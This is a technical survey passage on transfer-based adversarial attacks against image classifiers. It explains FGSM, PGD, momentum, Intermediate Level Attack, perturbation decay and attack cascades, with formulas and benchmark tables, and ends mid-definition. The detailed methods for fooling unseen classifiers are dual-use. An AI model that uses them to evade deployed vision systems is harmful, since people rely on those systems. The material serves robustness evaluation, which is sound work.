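# Chaining adversarial attacks to fool unseen image classifiers

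## Transfer attacks and the ways of combining them

An adversarial example is an image altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is often invisible. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

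Adversarial images are used to measure robustness. A tester can try to prove that no small change will fool a classifier, which is hard, or can attack the classifier and count the failures. Counting failures gives only an upper bound on robustness, so a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust. Defensive distillation, a training method that had looked promising, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image. If one attack misses failures that another would find, running several in sequence might give a more accurate estimate.

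The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how much an attack may change an image. It usually caps the change to each colour value, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients through it, while one with query access can only submit images and see the outputs. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) divides query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in each class, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label.

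In a pure transfer attack, the attacker builds the image using a surrogate model they have access to, without querying the target model, whose weights they cannot see. They then send the finished image to the target. An example transfers if it fools the target as well as the surrogate. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset.

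An attacker's access to a network makes a large difference to its measured robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It still labelled 64% of images correctly under transfer attacks, but only 46% under their strongest white-box attack. Testing with transfer attacks alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points.

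### The update rules

Most attacks start from a loss $J(x, y)$, a number that rises as the surrogate becomes less confident in the correct label $y$ for image $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

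This would be the best possible move if the loss were a straight slope around the image. It usually isn't, so the iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

The clip pulls any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the budget.

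Suppose a pixel has a value of 100, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, so that its permitted range is 92 to 108. If the first gradient at this pixel is +0.003, the value rises to 105, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. The attacker then recomputes the gradient on the whole altered image and finds +0.2 at this pixel. Another step would give 110, which the clip reduces to 108. If the second gradient had been negative, the value would have returned to 100. Many studies set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, in which case the steps can never leave the permitted range and the clip has no effect.

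Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

If the random draw for our pixel is $-3$, the pixel starts at 97, and two upward steps take it to 102 and then 107. Because the start is random, the attacker can run the attack again from a different point and keep the best result.

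Momentum changes the direction of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running sum $g$ of past gradients, starting from $g_0 = 0$, and step along its sign. This is MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

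Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how much of the running sum carries over to the next step. Transfer peaked at about $\mu = 1$. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradient is +6 millionths at the first step and −2 millionths at the second. I-FGSM would decrease the pixel's value at the second step. With $\mu = 1$, the running sum is still +4 millionths, so MI-FGSM increases the value again.

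The Carlini-Wagner margin loss replaces $J$ and leaves the stepping rule open. It works on the logits $Z_i$, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the attacker minimises

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

If the correct class scores 9 and the best wrong class 7, the loss is 2. It falls below zero once a wrong class leads, and stops falling when that lead reaches $\kappa$. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, adds $\kappa$ to both terms, which only shifts the loss by a constant. The original attack combines this loss with a second term that keeps the change to the image small, while Zheng and colleagues write score-based attacks as a margin loss within a fixed perturbation budget. $\kappa$ matters for transfer because a high value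 pushes the image well past the surrogate's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples built on an undefended network to fool a distilled one.

### Why a converged attack can transfer badly

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Among the basic attacks, those that did better on the surrogate did worse on the target. The surrogate was ResNet-50, the budget was 16/255, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. The figures are the percentage of 1,000 images that each model mislabelled.

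| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM fooled the surrogate almost every time and did worse than a single crude step on every other model.

Overfitting is the usual explanation for why iterative attacks transfer poorly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) suggested that these attacks fit one network's particular parameters, but they did not pursue the idea. Dong and colleagues developed it by explaining that networks trained on the same task draw similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has its own unusual regions where the label flips. An attack that takes small, greedy steps can settle in one of these regions, which another model lacks. In their tests on Inception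 v3, I-FGSM's success against other models fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) explicitly assumes something related, that directions computed close to the clean image transfer better than those computed far from it.

Overfitting is probably only part of the reason I-FGSM transfers less well than FGSM. I-FGSM also changes the image less, which may reduce transfer. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, whereas ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ leave a pixel short of it whenever its gradient changes sign along the way. Dong and colleagues note that momentum makes the overall perturbation larger and that this may help.

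More steps won't solve the attacker's problem, because success on the surrogate is already near 100% and the surrogate's loss is a poor guide to whether an image will fool other models. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the endpoints were far apart, at angles close to 90°. Many different altered images therefore do about equally well on the surrogate, and the attacker can't tell from the loss which of them would fool another model. This is why an attacker might spend the remaining computation on a second attack, with a different loss or a different way of stepping, in the hope that it does not share the first one's faults.

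### Four things that go by the name of combination

- In a relay cascade each stage passes an image, or a direction, to the next: MI-FGSM makes an adversarial example, and the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) then refines it using the surrogate's inner layers.
- In a fallback cascade each attack starts afresh on the images that earlier attacks failed to break: AutoAttack, a standard test suite for defended models, works this way.
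- Several techniques can merge in one gradient step: DI-TI-MI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image, smooths the resulting gradient and adds momentum, all before it moves a pixel.
- One attack can run on several surrogates at once: MI-FGSM can follow the gradient of three networks' averaged logits.

Only relay and fallback are cascades, meaning procedures that run two or more attacks in a set order. A cascade needs an attack policy, which lists the attacks in order, with the budget and number of steps for each. The Composite Adversarial Attacks method searches for a good policy. Despite its long name, DI-TI-MI-FGSM, which *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) uses as a baseline, is a single attack with a single loop, so it is not a cascade.

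The attack on several surrogates is the rival that any cascade has to beat, since it tackles overfitting directly: an image that fools several models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Dong and colleagues fuse $K$ surrogates by taking a weighted sum of their logits,

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

and then run MI-FGSM on the loss of the fused model. With Inception v3 as the target, the best single surrogate gave 69.8% success and three surrogates together gave 87.9%. Averaging the networks' probabilities or their losses instead of their logits gave 83.3% and 81.9%. Models trained to resist attack held up better. The sturdiest of them mislabelled 23.3% of the images even when the attacker used six surrogates.

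The ensemble used three times as many gradient computations, and Dong and colleagues tested no more than ten steps on a single surrogate, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. But Wang and colleagues also found an advantage for ensembles in their benchmark. A plain ensemble of four convolutional networks fooled ViT, a transformer outside the ensemble, 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone.

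The choice of surrogate affects transfer even when an attack uses only one. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that shared architecture, training data and algorithm and differed only in their random weights. With the same attack settings, they gave noticeably different transfer to 100 target models. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020), attacks on a surrogate whose training had stopped early beat a relay cascade (MI-FGSM followed by ILA) by seven to ten percentage points. A cascade that uses the same surrogate throughout does not address the error that comes from the choice of surrogate.

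It is less clear how to pick a good surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, took one from each tenth of the ranking and used each as a surrogate to attack the rest. The surrogate's robustness did not predict how well attacks transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 across nine attacks. Ten surrogates is a small sample, though, and a correlation of 0.5 would be useful if it held up in a larger one.

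### Counting cost and success

Computation is usually measured in gradient evaluations, each of which computes the surrogate's gradient once for one image. FGSM needs one, ten steps of I-FGSM need ten, and ten steps on four surrogates need forty. This measure is imperfect because it leaves out other computation, such as the extra forward pass through the network in each iteration of the attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

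A fallback cascade can need considerably fewer gradient evaluations than a relay cascade. If a ten-step attack is followed by a twenty-step attack on 100 images, a relay cascade runs both attacks on every image, which takes 3,000 gradient evaluations. If the first attack succeeds on 60 images, a fallback cascade runs the second on only the remaining 40, for a total of 1,000 + 800 = 1,800.

That saving depends on knowing which 60 images fooled the target. When the target is hidden, the attacker has to find out through queries, each of which submits one image to the target and reads its label or scores. Checking the first stage therefore takes 100 queries. An attacker without queries can only check against the surrogate, where I-FGSM already fools the model on nearly every image, so almost none would be left for the second attack.

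Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the target model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of altered images that the target mislabels, and it can change depending on which images are counted. If a target labels 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly but only 300 after the attack, its robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate over all 1,000 images is 70%, but 200 of those 700 errors existed before the attack. Over the 800 images that the target first labeled correctly, the attack caused 500 errors, a success rate of 62.5%. Some studies count only images that fooled the surrogate. If 600 of the 800 did, and 450 of those also fooled the target, the success rate is 75%.

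The 2016 paper by Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starts. Among images that had fooled the first copy, FGSM fooled the second 56% of the time and the iterative attack 46%. Over all altered images, the second copy's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack. FGSM's lead fell from ten points to one mostly because the iterative attack had fooled the first copy with more images. Wang and colleagues count over all altered images and still find FGSM 18 points ahead on VGG-16, so the overfitting result does not depend on the denominator, although its size can.

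Dong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using 1,000 images whose clean versions all their models label correctly, so success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%. Zheng and colleagues define transfer by whether the target's label changes at all, so a switch from one wrong label to another would also count.

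## Refining a finished adversarial example: the Intermediate Level Attack

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, proposed the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which measures how a first attack changed the surrogate's hidden-layer activations, keeps the direction of that change, and starts again from the clean image. A more obvious way to build a relay cascade is to have the second attack continue changing the first attack's image.

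A classifier processes an image in layers. Each hidden layer produces a long list of numbers, known as features, and the final layer turns the last features into class scores. Write $F_l(x)$ for the features of image $x$ at layer $l$. The attack has four steps:

1. A baseline attack such as I-FGSM makes a reference example $x'$ from the clean image $x$.
2. The attacker runs both images through the surrogate and subtracts their features at layer $l$. The difference, $\Delta' = F_l(x') - F_l(x)$, is the guide.
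3. A new image $x''$ starts out equal to $x$.
4. At each iteration the attacker computes $\Delta'' = F_l(x'') - F_l(x)$, changes the pixels so that $\Delta''$ reaches further along the guide, and clips the result to the budget.

How far $\Delta''$ reaches along the guide is its projection, so the attacker minimises the projection loss

$$L = -\,\Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

The exact projection would also divide by the guide's length, but that length is fixed and doesn't affect which image scores best. The attack updates the pixels with the same sign steps as I-FGSM. At the first iteration, $\Delta''$ and the loss are both zero, but the gradient is nonzero and gives the pixel changes that would push the features along the guide.

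Take a layer with only two features and a guide of (3, 4), whose length is 5. Here is how the loss would rank some possible displacements:

| $\Delta''$ | Length | Dot product with guide | Projection | Cosine of angle to guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the reference itself | 5.0 | 25 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| (8, 0) | 8.0 | 24 | 4.8 | 0.60 |
| (4.2, 5.6) | 7.0 | 35 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| (9, 3) | 9.5 | 39 | 7.8 | 0.82 |

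The displacement (8, 0) is longer than the reference but scores worse, because too little of its length is in the guide's direction. The displacement (9, 3) scores highest, although it lies 35° away from the guide. Under ILA, enough extra length can make up for some loss of direction.

Huang and colleagues intended this trade-off. Random noise rarely fools a network, so a perturbation's direction matters, but they also found that larger perturbations generally work better than smaller ones. The attack budget limits how far the pixels can move but sets no such limit on the features, and two images equally close to the original can have very different features. ILA therefore looks for the image within that budget whose features have moved furthest in a direction already known to fool a classifier.

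A second version, the flexible loss, makes the exchange explicit:

$$L = -\,c\,\frac{\|\Delta''\|}{\|\Delta'\|} \;-\; \frac{\Delta''}{\|\Delta''\|} \cdot \frac{\Delta'}{\|\Delta'\|}$$

The first term rewards length, and the second is the cosine of the angle to the guide. (The published formula divides by $\|\Delta''\|$ twice in the second term, which looks like a misprint.) In the example, (9, 3) beats (4.2, 5.6) only if $c$ is above about 0.36. With the best settings for both losses, the flexible loss lowered the target models' accuracy by only about one percentage point more. The best $c$ differed between target models, so an attacker who can't test on the target has no obvious way to choose it.

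### What the second stage inherits

The second stage of ILA starts from the clean image and can use the whole perturbation budget. It takes only a direction, the guide, from the reference image, which has no further use once the attacker has the guide. Huang and colleagues describe ILA as fine-tuning an existing adversarial example, which may suggest that the second stage edits the reference image, but it doesn't.

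The reference therefore doesn't have to transfer well itself. DeepFool is an attack that looks for roughly the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet18 surrogate, GoogLeNet still labelled 89.3% of DeepFool's images correctly. When ILA used those images as references, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell to 50.7%. Some of that gain must come from making larger changes to the images, since DeepFool's changes are small and ILA can use the full budget. The quality of the reference still matters, because using I-FGSM references lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 35.8%.

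### Choosing the layer

ILA needs a layer, and an attacker without queries has to choose it using the surrogate alone. Huang and colleagues run ILA once for each candidate layer. For each run, they measure how much the new images disturb every layer $k$ of the surrogate, relative to the reference:

$$f(k) = \frac{\|\Delta''_k\|}{\|\Delta'_k\|}$$

A value of 3 means that ILA moved the features at layer $k$ three times as far as the baseline attack did. Each run gives one curve of these values across the network. The attacker picks the latest layer at which a curve has a peak, which in ResNet18 is the third of the four main blocks.

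ILA works best at a layer late in the network, but not at its end. Huang and colleagues estimated the ideal direction with a perturbation that fooled all four of their networks. The angle between I-FGSM's displacement and this ideal one was smaller at later layers. Using the ideal displacement as the guide improved ILA a lot at early layers and hardly at all at late ones, which fits the idea that early layers give poor guides. The rest of the network also becomes more nearly linear towards the end, so a straight push along the guide is more likely to cross the decision boundary.

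They suggest that in the last few layers, the surrogate's boundary becomes straighter than the boundary that different networks share, and ILA starts to exploit the surrogate's boundary instead of the shared one. To test this, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18. ILA's transfer declined less at late layers when they put a nonlinear function after each added layer, as expected if their explanation is right.

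With MI-FGSM as the baseline, the selection rule picked the best layer for three of the four surrogates, and its choice for GoogLeNet was at most 1.3 percentage points worse than the best. It did worse with a Carlini-Wagner reference on GoogLeNet, where DenseNet121's accuracy under attack was 58.3% at the chosen layer and 51.0% at the best one. Huang and colleagues tested the rule on the same four networks where they first noticed the pattern, so the test isn't independent.

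### The test at equal numbers of steps

Huang and colleagues compared twenty steps of a baseline attack with ten steps of the same attack followed by ten of ILA, so that the second stage would not gain an unfair advantage from extra steps. The table gives robust accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, with ResNet18 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. All four models had a clean accuracy of about 95%.

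| Model | I-FGSM, 20 steps | I-FGSM 10 + ILA 10 | MI-FGSM, 20 steps | MI-FGSM 10 + ILA 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 3.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| SENet18 | 44.4 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6 | 35.8 | 45.1 | 37.7 |

With MI-FGSM as the baseline, ILA reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 45.1% to 37.7% but raised accuracy on the surrogate, the only model whose gradients the cascade used, from 5.7% to 11.3%. The cascade was more effective than MI-FGSM alone on all three other models, so an attacker who compared the two methods only on the surrogate would have chosen the one that transfers less well.

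ILA can improve transfer without reducing success on the surrogate. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, ILA lowered the surrogate's own accuracy from 6.4% to 4.0% and GoogLeNet's from 36.3% to 30.3%. With ResNet18, the attack loses some success on the surrogate because it targets an earlier layer, which is better for transfer. When Huang and colleagues targeted ResNet18's final layer instead, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 2.3%, lower than with twenty steps of MI-FGSM, so the projection loss can evidently fool the surrogate very well.

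ILA used a step size of 0.006, while the baselines used 0.002. This difference probably doesn't explain ILA's gain. In a separate test on 1,600 images, larger steps barely changed I-FGSM's transfer and made MI-FGSM's worse.

The gains were even bigger on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Huang and colleagues generated the reference with DI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The surrogate was Inception v3 and the budget was 0.06, about 15/255. Inception-v4's accuracy on 5,000 images was 50.2% against twenty steps of DI-FGSM and 26.7% against the version with ILA. When the reference came from TAP, an attack that already maximises disturbance at every hidden layer, ILA lowered accuracy only from 21.5% to 16.3%. ILA seems to add less when the first stage has already done similar work.

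These ImageNet figures may overstate how well ILA works. Huang and colleagues label them as results for the optimal layer. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, that label means a layer they selected by testing on the target models, which a real transfer attacker can't do.

### Building the guide from every step

ILA uses only the last image the baseline attack produces and ignores the earlier ones. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) asked whether the last image is the right one to use. They ran I-FGSM for different numbers of steps on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, with and without ILA. Longer runs transferred better without ILA, but ILA's results transferred better when its reference came from ten steps rather than a hundred.

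Li, Guo and Chen conclude that the early results overfit less to the surrogate. The step size probably matters too. It was 1/255 with a budget of 0.03, or almost 8/255, so ten steps could leave many pixels short of the limit, and a longer run could use more of the budget. That helps an image sent straight to the target but not a guide, because ILA uses only the guide's direction.

Their method fits a straight-line model that predicts the surrogate's loss from its features. Let $\Delta_t$ be the feature displacement after $t$ baseline steps, scaled to length 1, and let $J_t$ be the loss at that point. They find the vector $w$ that minimises

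$$\sum_{t=0}^{p} \left(w \cdot \Delta_t - J_t\right)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The second stage works as in ILA, with $w$ as the guide. The term with $\lambda$ keeps $w$ small, which is necessary because there are only about ten displacements and thousands of features. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ points in the same direction as the weighted sum $\sum_t J_t \Delta_t$. Li, Guo and Chen used this version in their main experiments. It avoids inverting a matrix, and its average success rate was less than 0.2 points below that of the best $\lambda$.

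For instance, suppose an early displacement points along (1, 0) with a loss of 1, and the final one points along (0.6, 0.8) with a loss of 4. The loss-weighted sum is (3.4, 3.2). ILA would use only the final direction as its guide, and adding the early step turns that guide by about ten degrees. If only the final displacement enters the sum, the method is identical to ILA.

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 0.03, they attacked ten target models with 5,000 images that those models had labelled correctly. These are the average success rates:

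| Baseline attack | Alone | Followed by ILA | Followed by ILA with the new guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.25 | 56.45 | 60.42 |
| PGD | 29.01 | 57.64 | 60.79 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.85 | 54.36 | 57.54 |
| TAP | 42.88 | 62.93 | 64.21 |

Most of the gain comes from adding a second stage, and the new guide adds between one and four points. At a budget of 0.1 the guide adds almost nothing, since ILA from an I-FGSM reference already succeeds 94.9% of the time. The comparison with the first column is uneven because the baseline appears to have run for only ten steps, while the second stage ran for 100 steps after a ten-step reference. The comparison between the last two columns is fair because both ran for the same number of steps and took about 2.34 seconds per hundred CIFAR-100 images on the same GPU.

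Used alone, MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM or PGD, but it gives ILA a worse reference example than either. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, ILA also did better with I-FGSM, lowering GoogLeNet's accuracy to 35.8% when it started from an I-FGSM example and to 37.7% when it started from an MI-FGSM one. A tester who picks the first attack by its own transfer rate could therefore get a weaker cascade.

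Li, Guo and Chen also drew the displacements from two baselines at once, ten from I-FGSM and ten from PGD. This raised average success to 62.82%, compared with 60.42% for I-FGSM alone and 60.79% for PGD alone. The improvement is a little surprising because the two attacks are very similar.

They followed Huang and colleagues' procedure for choosing the layer and also tried the alternatives. Even the worst layer gave better transfer than the baseline attack. An attacker who chose a poor layer would lose some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

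### Passing on only the momentum

A first stage can also hand over a direction in pixel space. MI-FGSM follows a running sum of gradients, and at its first few steps that sum contains very little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, fill it in advance. They run five exploratory steps of MI-FGSM, throw away the resulting image, and start the real attack from the clean image with the running sum they have built up:

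$$x_0 = x, \qquad g_0 = g_P$$

Here $P = 5$ is the number of exploratory steps. The real attack then takes ten ordinary steps.

With $\mu = 1$, the inherited sum never decays, so it can outweigh the first gradients of the real attack where they point in the opposite direction.

The exploratory steps are ten times as large as the ordinary ones. If an ordinary step is a tenth of the budget, a single exploratory step can move a pixel to its limit. The five gradients therefore come from widely separated images, and the direction they share is less likely to depend on the surrogate's behaviour near the clean image.

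To test whether the large steps are enough without the restart, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared their method with a continuous attack that took five large steps and then ten small ones, without going back to the clean image. The underlying attack was MI-FGSM with several image transformations in the same loop, and the surrogate was Inception v3. The averages below come from their results for each target model, on 1,000 images that the models had labelled correctly.

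| Attack | Success on three ordinary models | Success on three models trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary steps | 80.7 | 57.1 |
| 5 large steps + 10 ordinary, continuous | 85.8 | 39.9 |
| 5 large steps, restart with momentum, 10 ordinary | 90.9 | 65.7 |

The last two attacks took the same number of steps of the same sizes. Restarting from the clean image raised the success rate by about 5 points on the ordinary models and 26 on the defended ones. This is more direct evidence that passing on a direction helps than the ILA experiments provide, because ILA's second stage also changes the loss. Averaged over all seven models, including the surrogate, the published success rates are 68.1% for the continuous attack and 81.3% for the restarted one.

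The gain over ten ordinary steps is harder to interpret because the restarted attack used fifteen gradient steps. A comparison with fifteen continuous ordinary steps would have been useful. The method also does little to help a weak attack against a defended model. When Wang, Chen and colleagues added it to plain MI-FGSM on Inception-v3, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 44.4% to 54.1%, but the rates on the three defended models changed by no more than one percentage point.

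### Does the second stage drift from its guide?

In the two-feature example, ILA favored a displacement 35° away from its guide because it was longer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, argue that this drift makes such two-stage attacks less effective than they could be. The first stage chooses a direction because it raises the surrogate's loss. The second stage moves away from that direction, and the projection loss doesn't measure whether the new one raises the surrogate's loss as much.

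They measured the drift on CIFAR-10, using two VGG-19 networks with identical lower layers as surrogate and target. The cosine between ILA's displacement and its guide was about 0.90, an angle of roughly 26°. When they compared displacements with the same projection onto the guide, those that drifted more produced a lower loss on the target. Displacements exactly along the guide beat ILA's result even when they were shorter.

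An attacker can't simply forbid drift, though, because there may be no image within the budget whose features land on a point further along the guide. Li and colleagues object that the first stage fixes the guide before anyone knows how far the features can move along it.

Their alternative, intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), looks for the direction and the distance together. Let $C$ be the part of the surrogate above layer $l$, which turns features into class scores. The attacker maximises

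$$J\left(C\left(F_l(x) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(F_l(x'') - F_l(x)\right)\right),\; y\right)$$

At each step the attacker computes the real displacement, divides it by $\gamma$, and sends the shortened version through the rest of the surrogate. If the real displacement is (6, 8) and $\gamma = 2$, the loss applies to (3, 4). When (3, 4) is enough to fool the upper layers, the finished image lies twice as far out in the same direction, because the real displacement is always $\gamma$ times the shortened one.

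In the VGG-19 experiment, this raised the target's loss from 4.08 under ILA to 4.54, although the displacement was shorter. Li and colleagues then ran larger comparisons, giving every method 100 steps. The figures are average success rates on 13 ImageNet models and seven CIFAR-10 models. ILA++, a later version of the attack, builds its guide from every baseline step.

| Attack | ImageNet, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 4/255 |
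|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.36 | 48.62 |
| ILA++ | 46.99 | 58.94 |
| ILPD | 57.06 | 62.82 |

The two-stage attack, ILA++, more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on ImageNet, so running I-FGSM for longer wouldn't have closed the gap that Li, Guo and Chen found in 2020. But the single-stage attack, ILPD, beat ILA++ by ten percentage points. ILPD also did better with other surrogates. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, it reached 46.6% and ILA++ reached 29.8%, even though ILA++ used its best layer and ILPD used a fixed one.

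These results are good evidence that ILPD is the stronger attack, but weaker evidence that drift is the reason. ILA's flexible loss already penalises drift, yet it gained only about a point in Huang and colleagues' tests, less than one would expect if drift from a given guide were the main problem. Unlike the flexible loss, ILPD can replace a bad guide, so its larger benefit may come from choosing a better direction.

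Another possible explanation, from Li and colleagues' own analysis, is that shortening the displacement makes the upper layers compute their gradient at features closer to those of the clean image. Surrogate and target gradients agreed better under ILPD than under I-FGSM, especially after the first twenty steps. By the same analysis, ILA's guide approximates a gradient taken at the clean features, so this effect may also explain some of ILA's success. Varying drift while holding the gradient's location fixed would help to separate the two explanations.

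### Refining attacks that aim for a chosen label

The attacks described so far succeed if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder and usually takes hundreds of steps, so a second stage of ten steps adds little computation.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, compared three such second stages: a targeted version of ILA, feature-space fine-tuning (FFT), and their own extension of FFT. Unlike the original ILA, FFT does pass on the finished image. It also computes a weight for every feature at the chosen layer:

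$$a = a_{\text{chosen}}(x') - \beta\, a_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The first term measures how strongly each feature of the reference image supports the chosen label. The attacker calculates it by taking the gradient of that label's logit with respect to the features and averaging it over randomly masked copies of the image. The second term is the same measure for the original label on the clean image. With $\beta = 0.2$, a feature that supports the chosen label by 0.5 and the original label by 1.0 gets a weight of 0.3. The second stage then starts from the reference image, increasing the features with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights.

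Zeng and colleagues found that during those last steps, the images tend to circle the edge of a region where the attack works well. Their extension, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), therefore takes a weighted average of the images along the path after five warm-up steps, giving each image 0.8 times the weight of the next. The average should lie closer to the middle of the region.

Each baseline ran for 200 steps alone, or for 160 steps followed by ten steps of refinement. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the figures are the percentage of 1,000 images that received the chosen label. The cross-entropy baseline raises the chosen label's probability, while the logit baseline raises its raw score.

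| Baseline | Surrogate → target | Alone | + ILA | + FFT | + AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.5 | 41.1 | 49.3 | 60.2 |
| Logit | ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 9.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| Logit | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 64.1 | 69.3 |

All three refinements helped in these cases, and they helped weak baselines most. ILA and FFT were within 3.5 points of each other on all twelve pairs of models when they followed the logit baseline. AaF was usually best, but averaging may not explain all of its advantage, because AaF also uses a different mask and smooths the feature weights. Refinement reduces the number of steps, but the reduction in computation is somewhat smaller for FFT and AaF because they need extra gradients for the masked copies.

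The choice of baseline can matter more than the refinement. On VGG-16, the logit attack alone reached 61.9%, higher than cross-entropy followed by any of the three second stages. Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024) make the same point in *TA feature FT*, the code page for FFT, where they advise against comparing FFT directly with a strong baseline and recommend testing each baseline with and without it.

A second stage can also make an attack less effective. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 surrogate that had received mild adversarial training. The logit attack then fooled DenseNet121 78.6% of the time on its own and 76.0% after FFT. AaF improved on the logit attack alone, but by less than one percentage point.

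These results don't settle whether one stage is better than two, because Zeng and colleagues' main comparisons include ILA but not perturbation decay, which Li and colleagues had tested only on untargeted attacks. A more recent targeted method does use a single loop. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) alters the surrogate's hidden features while the attack is running. It combines random changes with learned ones that counteract the attack, and mixes in features from unrelated clean images. The attack has to reach the chosen label despite this interference, which is meant to stop it from relying on the surrogate's peculiarities.

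## Searching for the best sequence: Composite Adversarial Attacks

Building a relay cascade by hand means choosing which attack goes first, which one follows and how many steps each gets. These choices are hard to guess. For example, MI-FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM when used alone but gives ILA a worse reference. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces CAA, which makes these choices with a search algorithm that tries sequences of existing attacks and looks for one that fools the classifier on many images with little computation. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, 2023) uses nearly the same name for a different kind of attack, which combines changes to properties such as hue, saturation and rotation.

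### A policy as nested attacks

Write $A_i(x; \epsilon_i, t_i)$ for the image that attack $i$ makes from image $x$ with budget $\epsilon_i$ and $t_i$ steps. A policy with three stages is then

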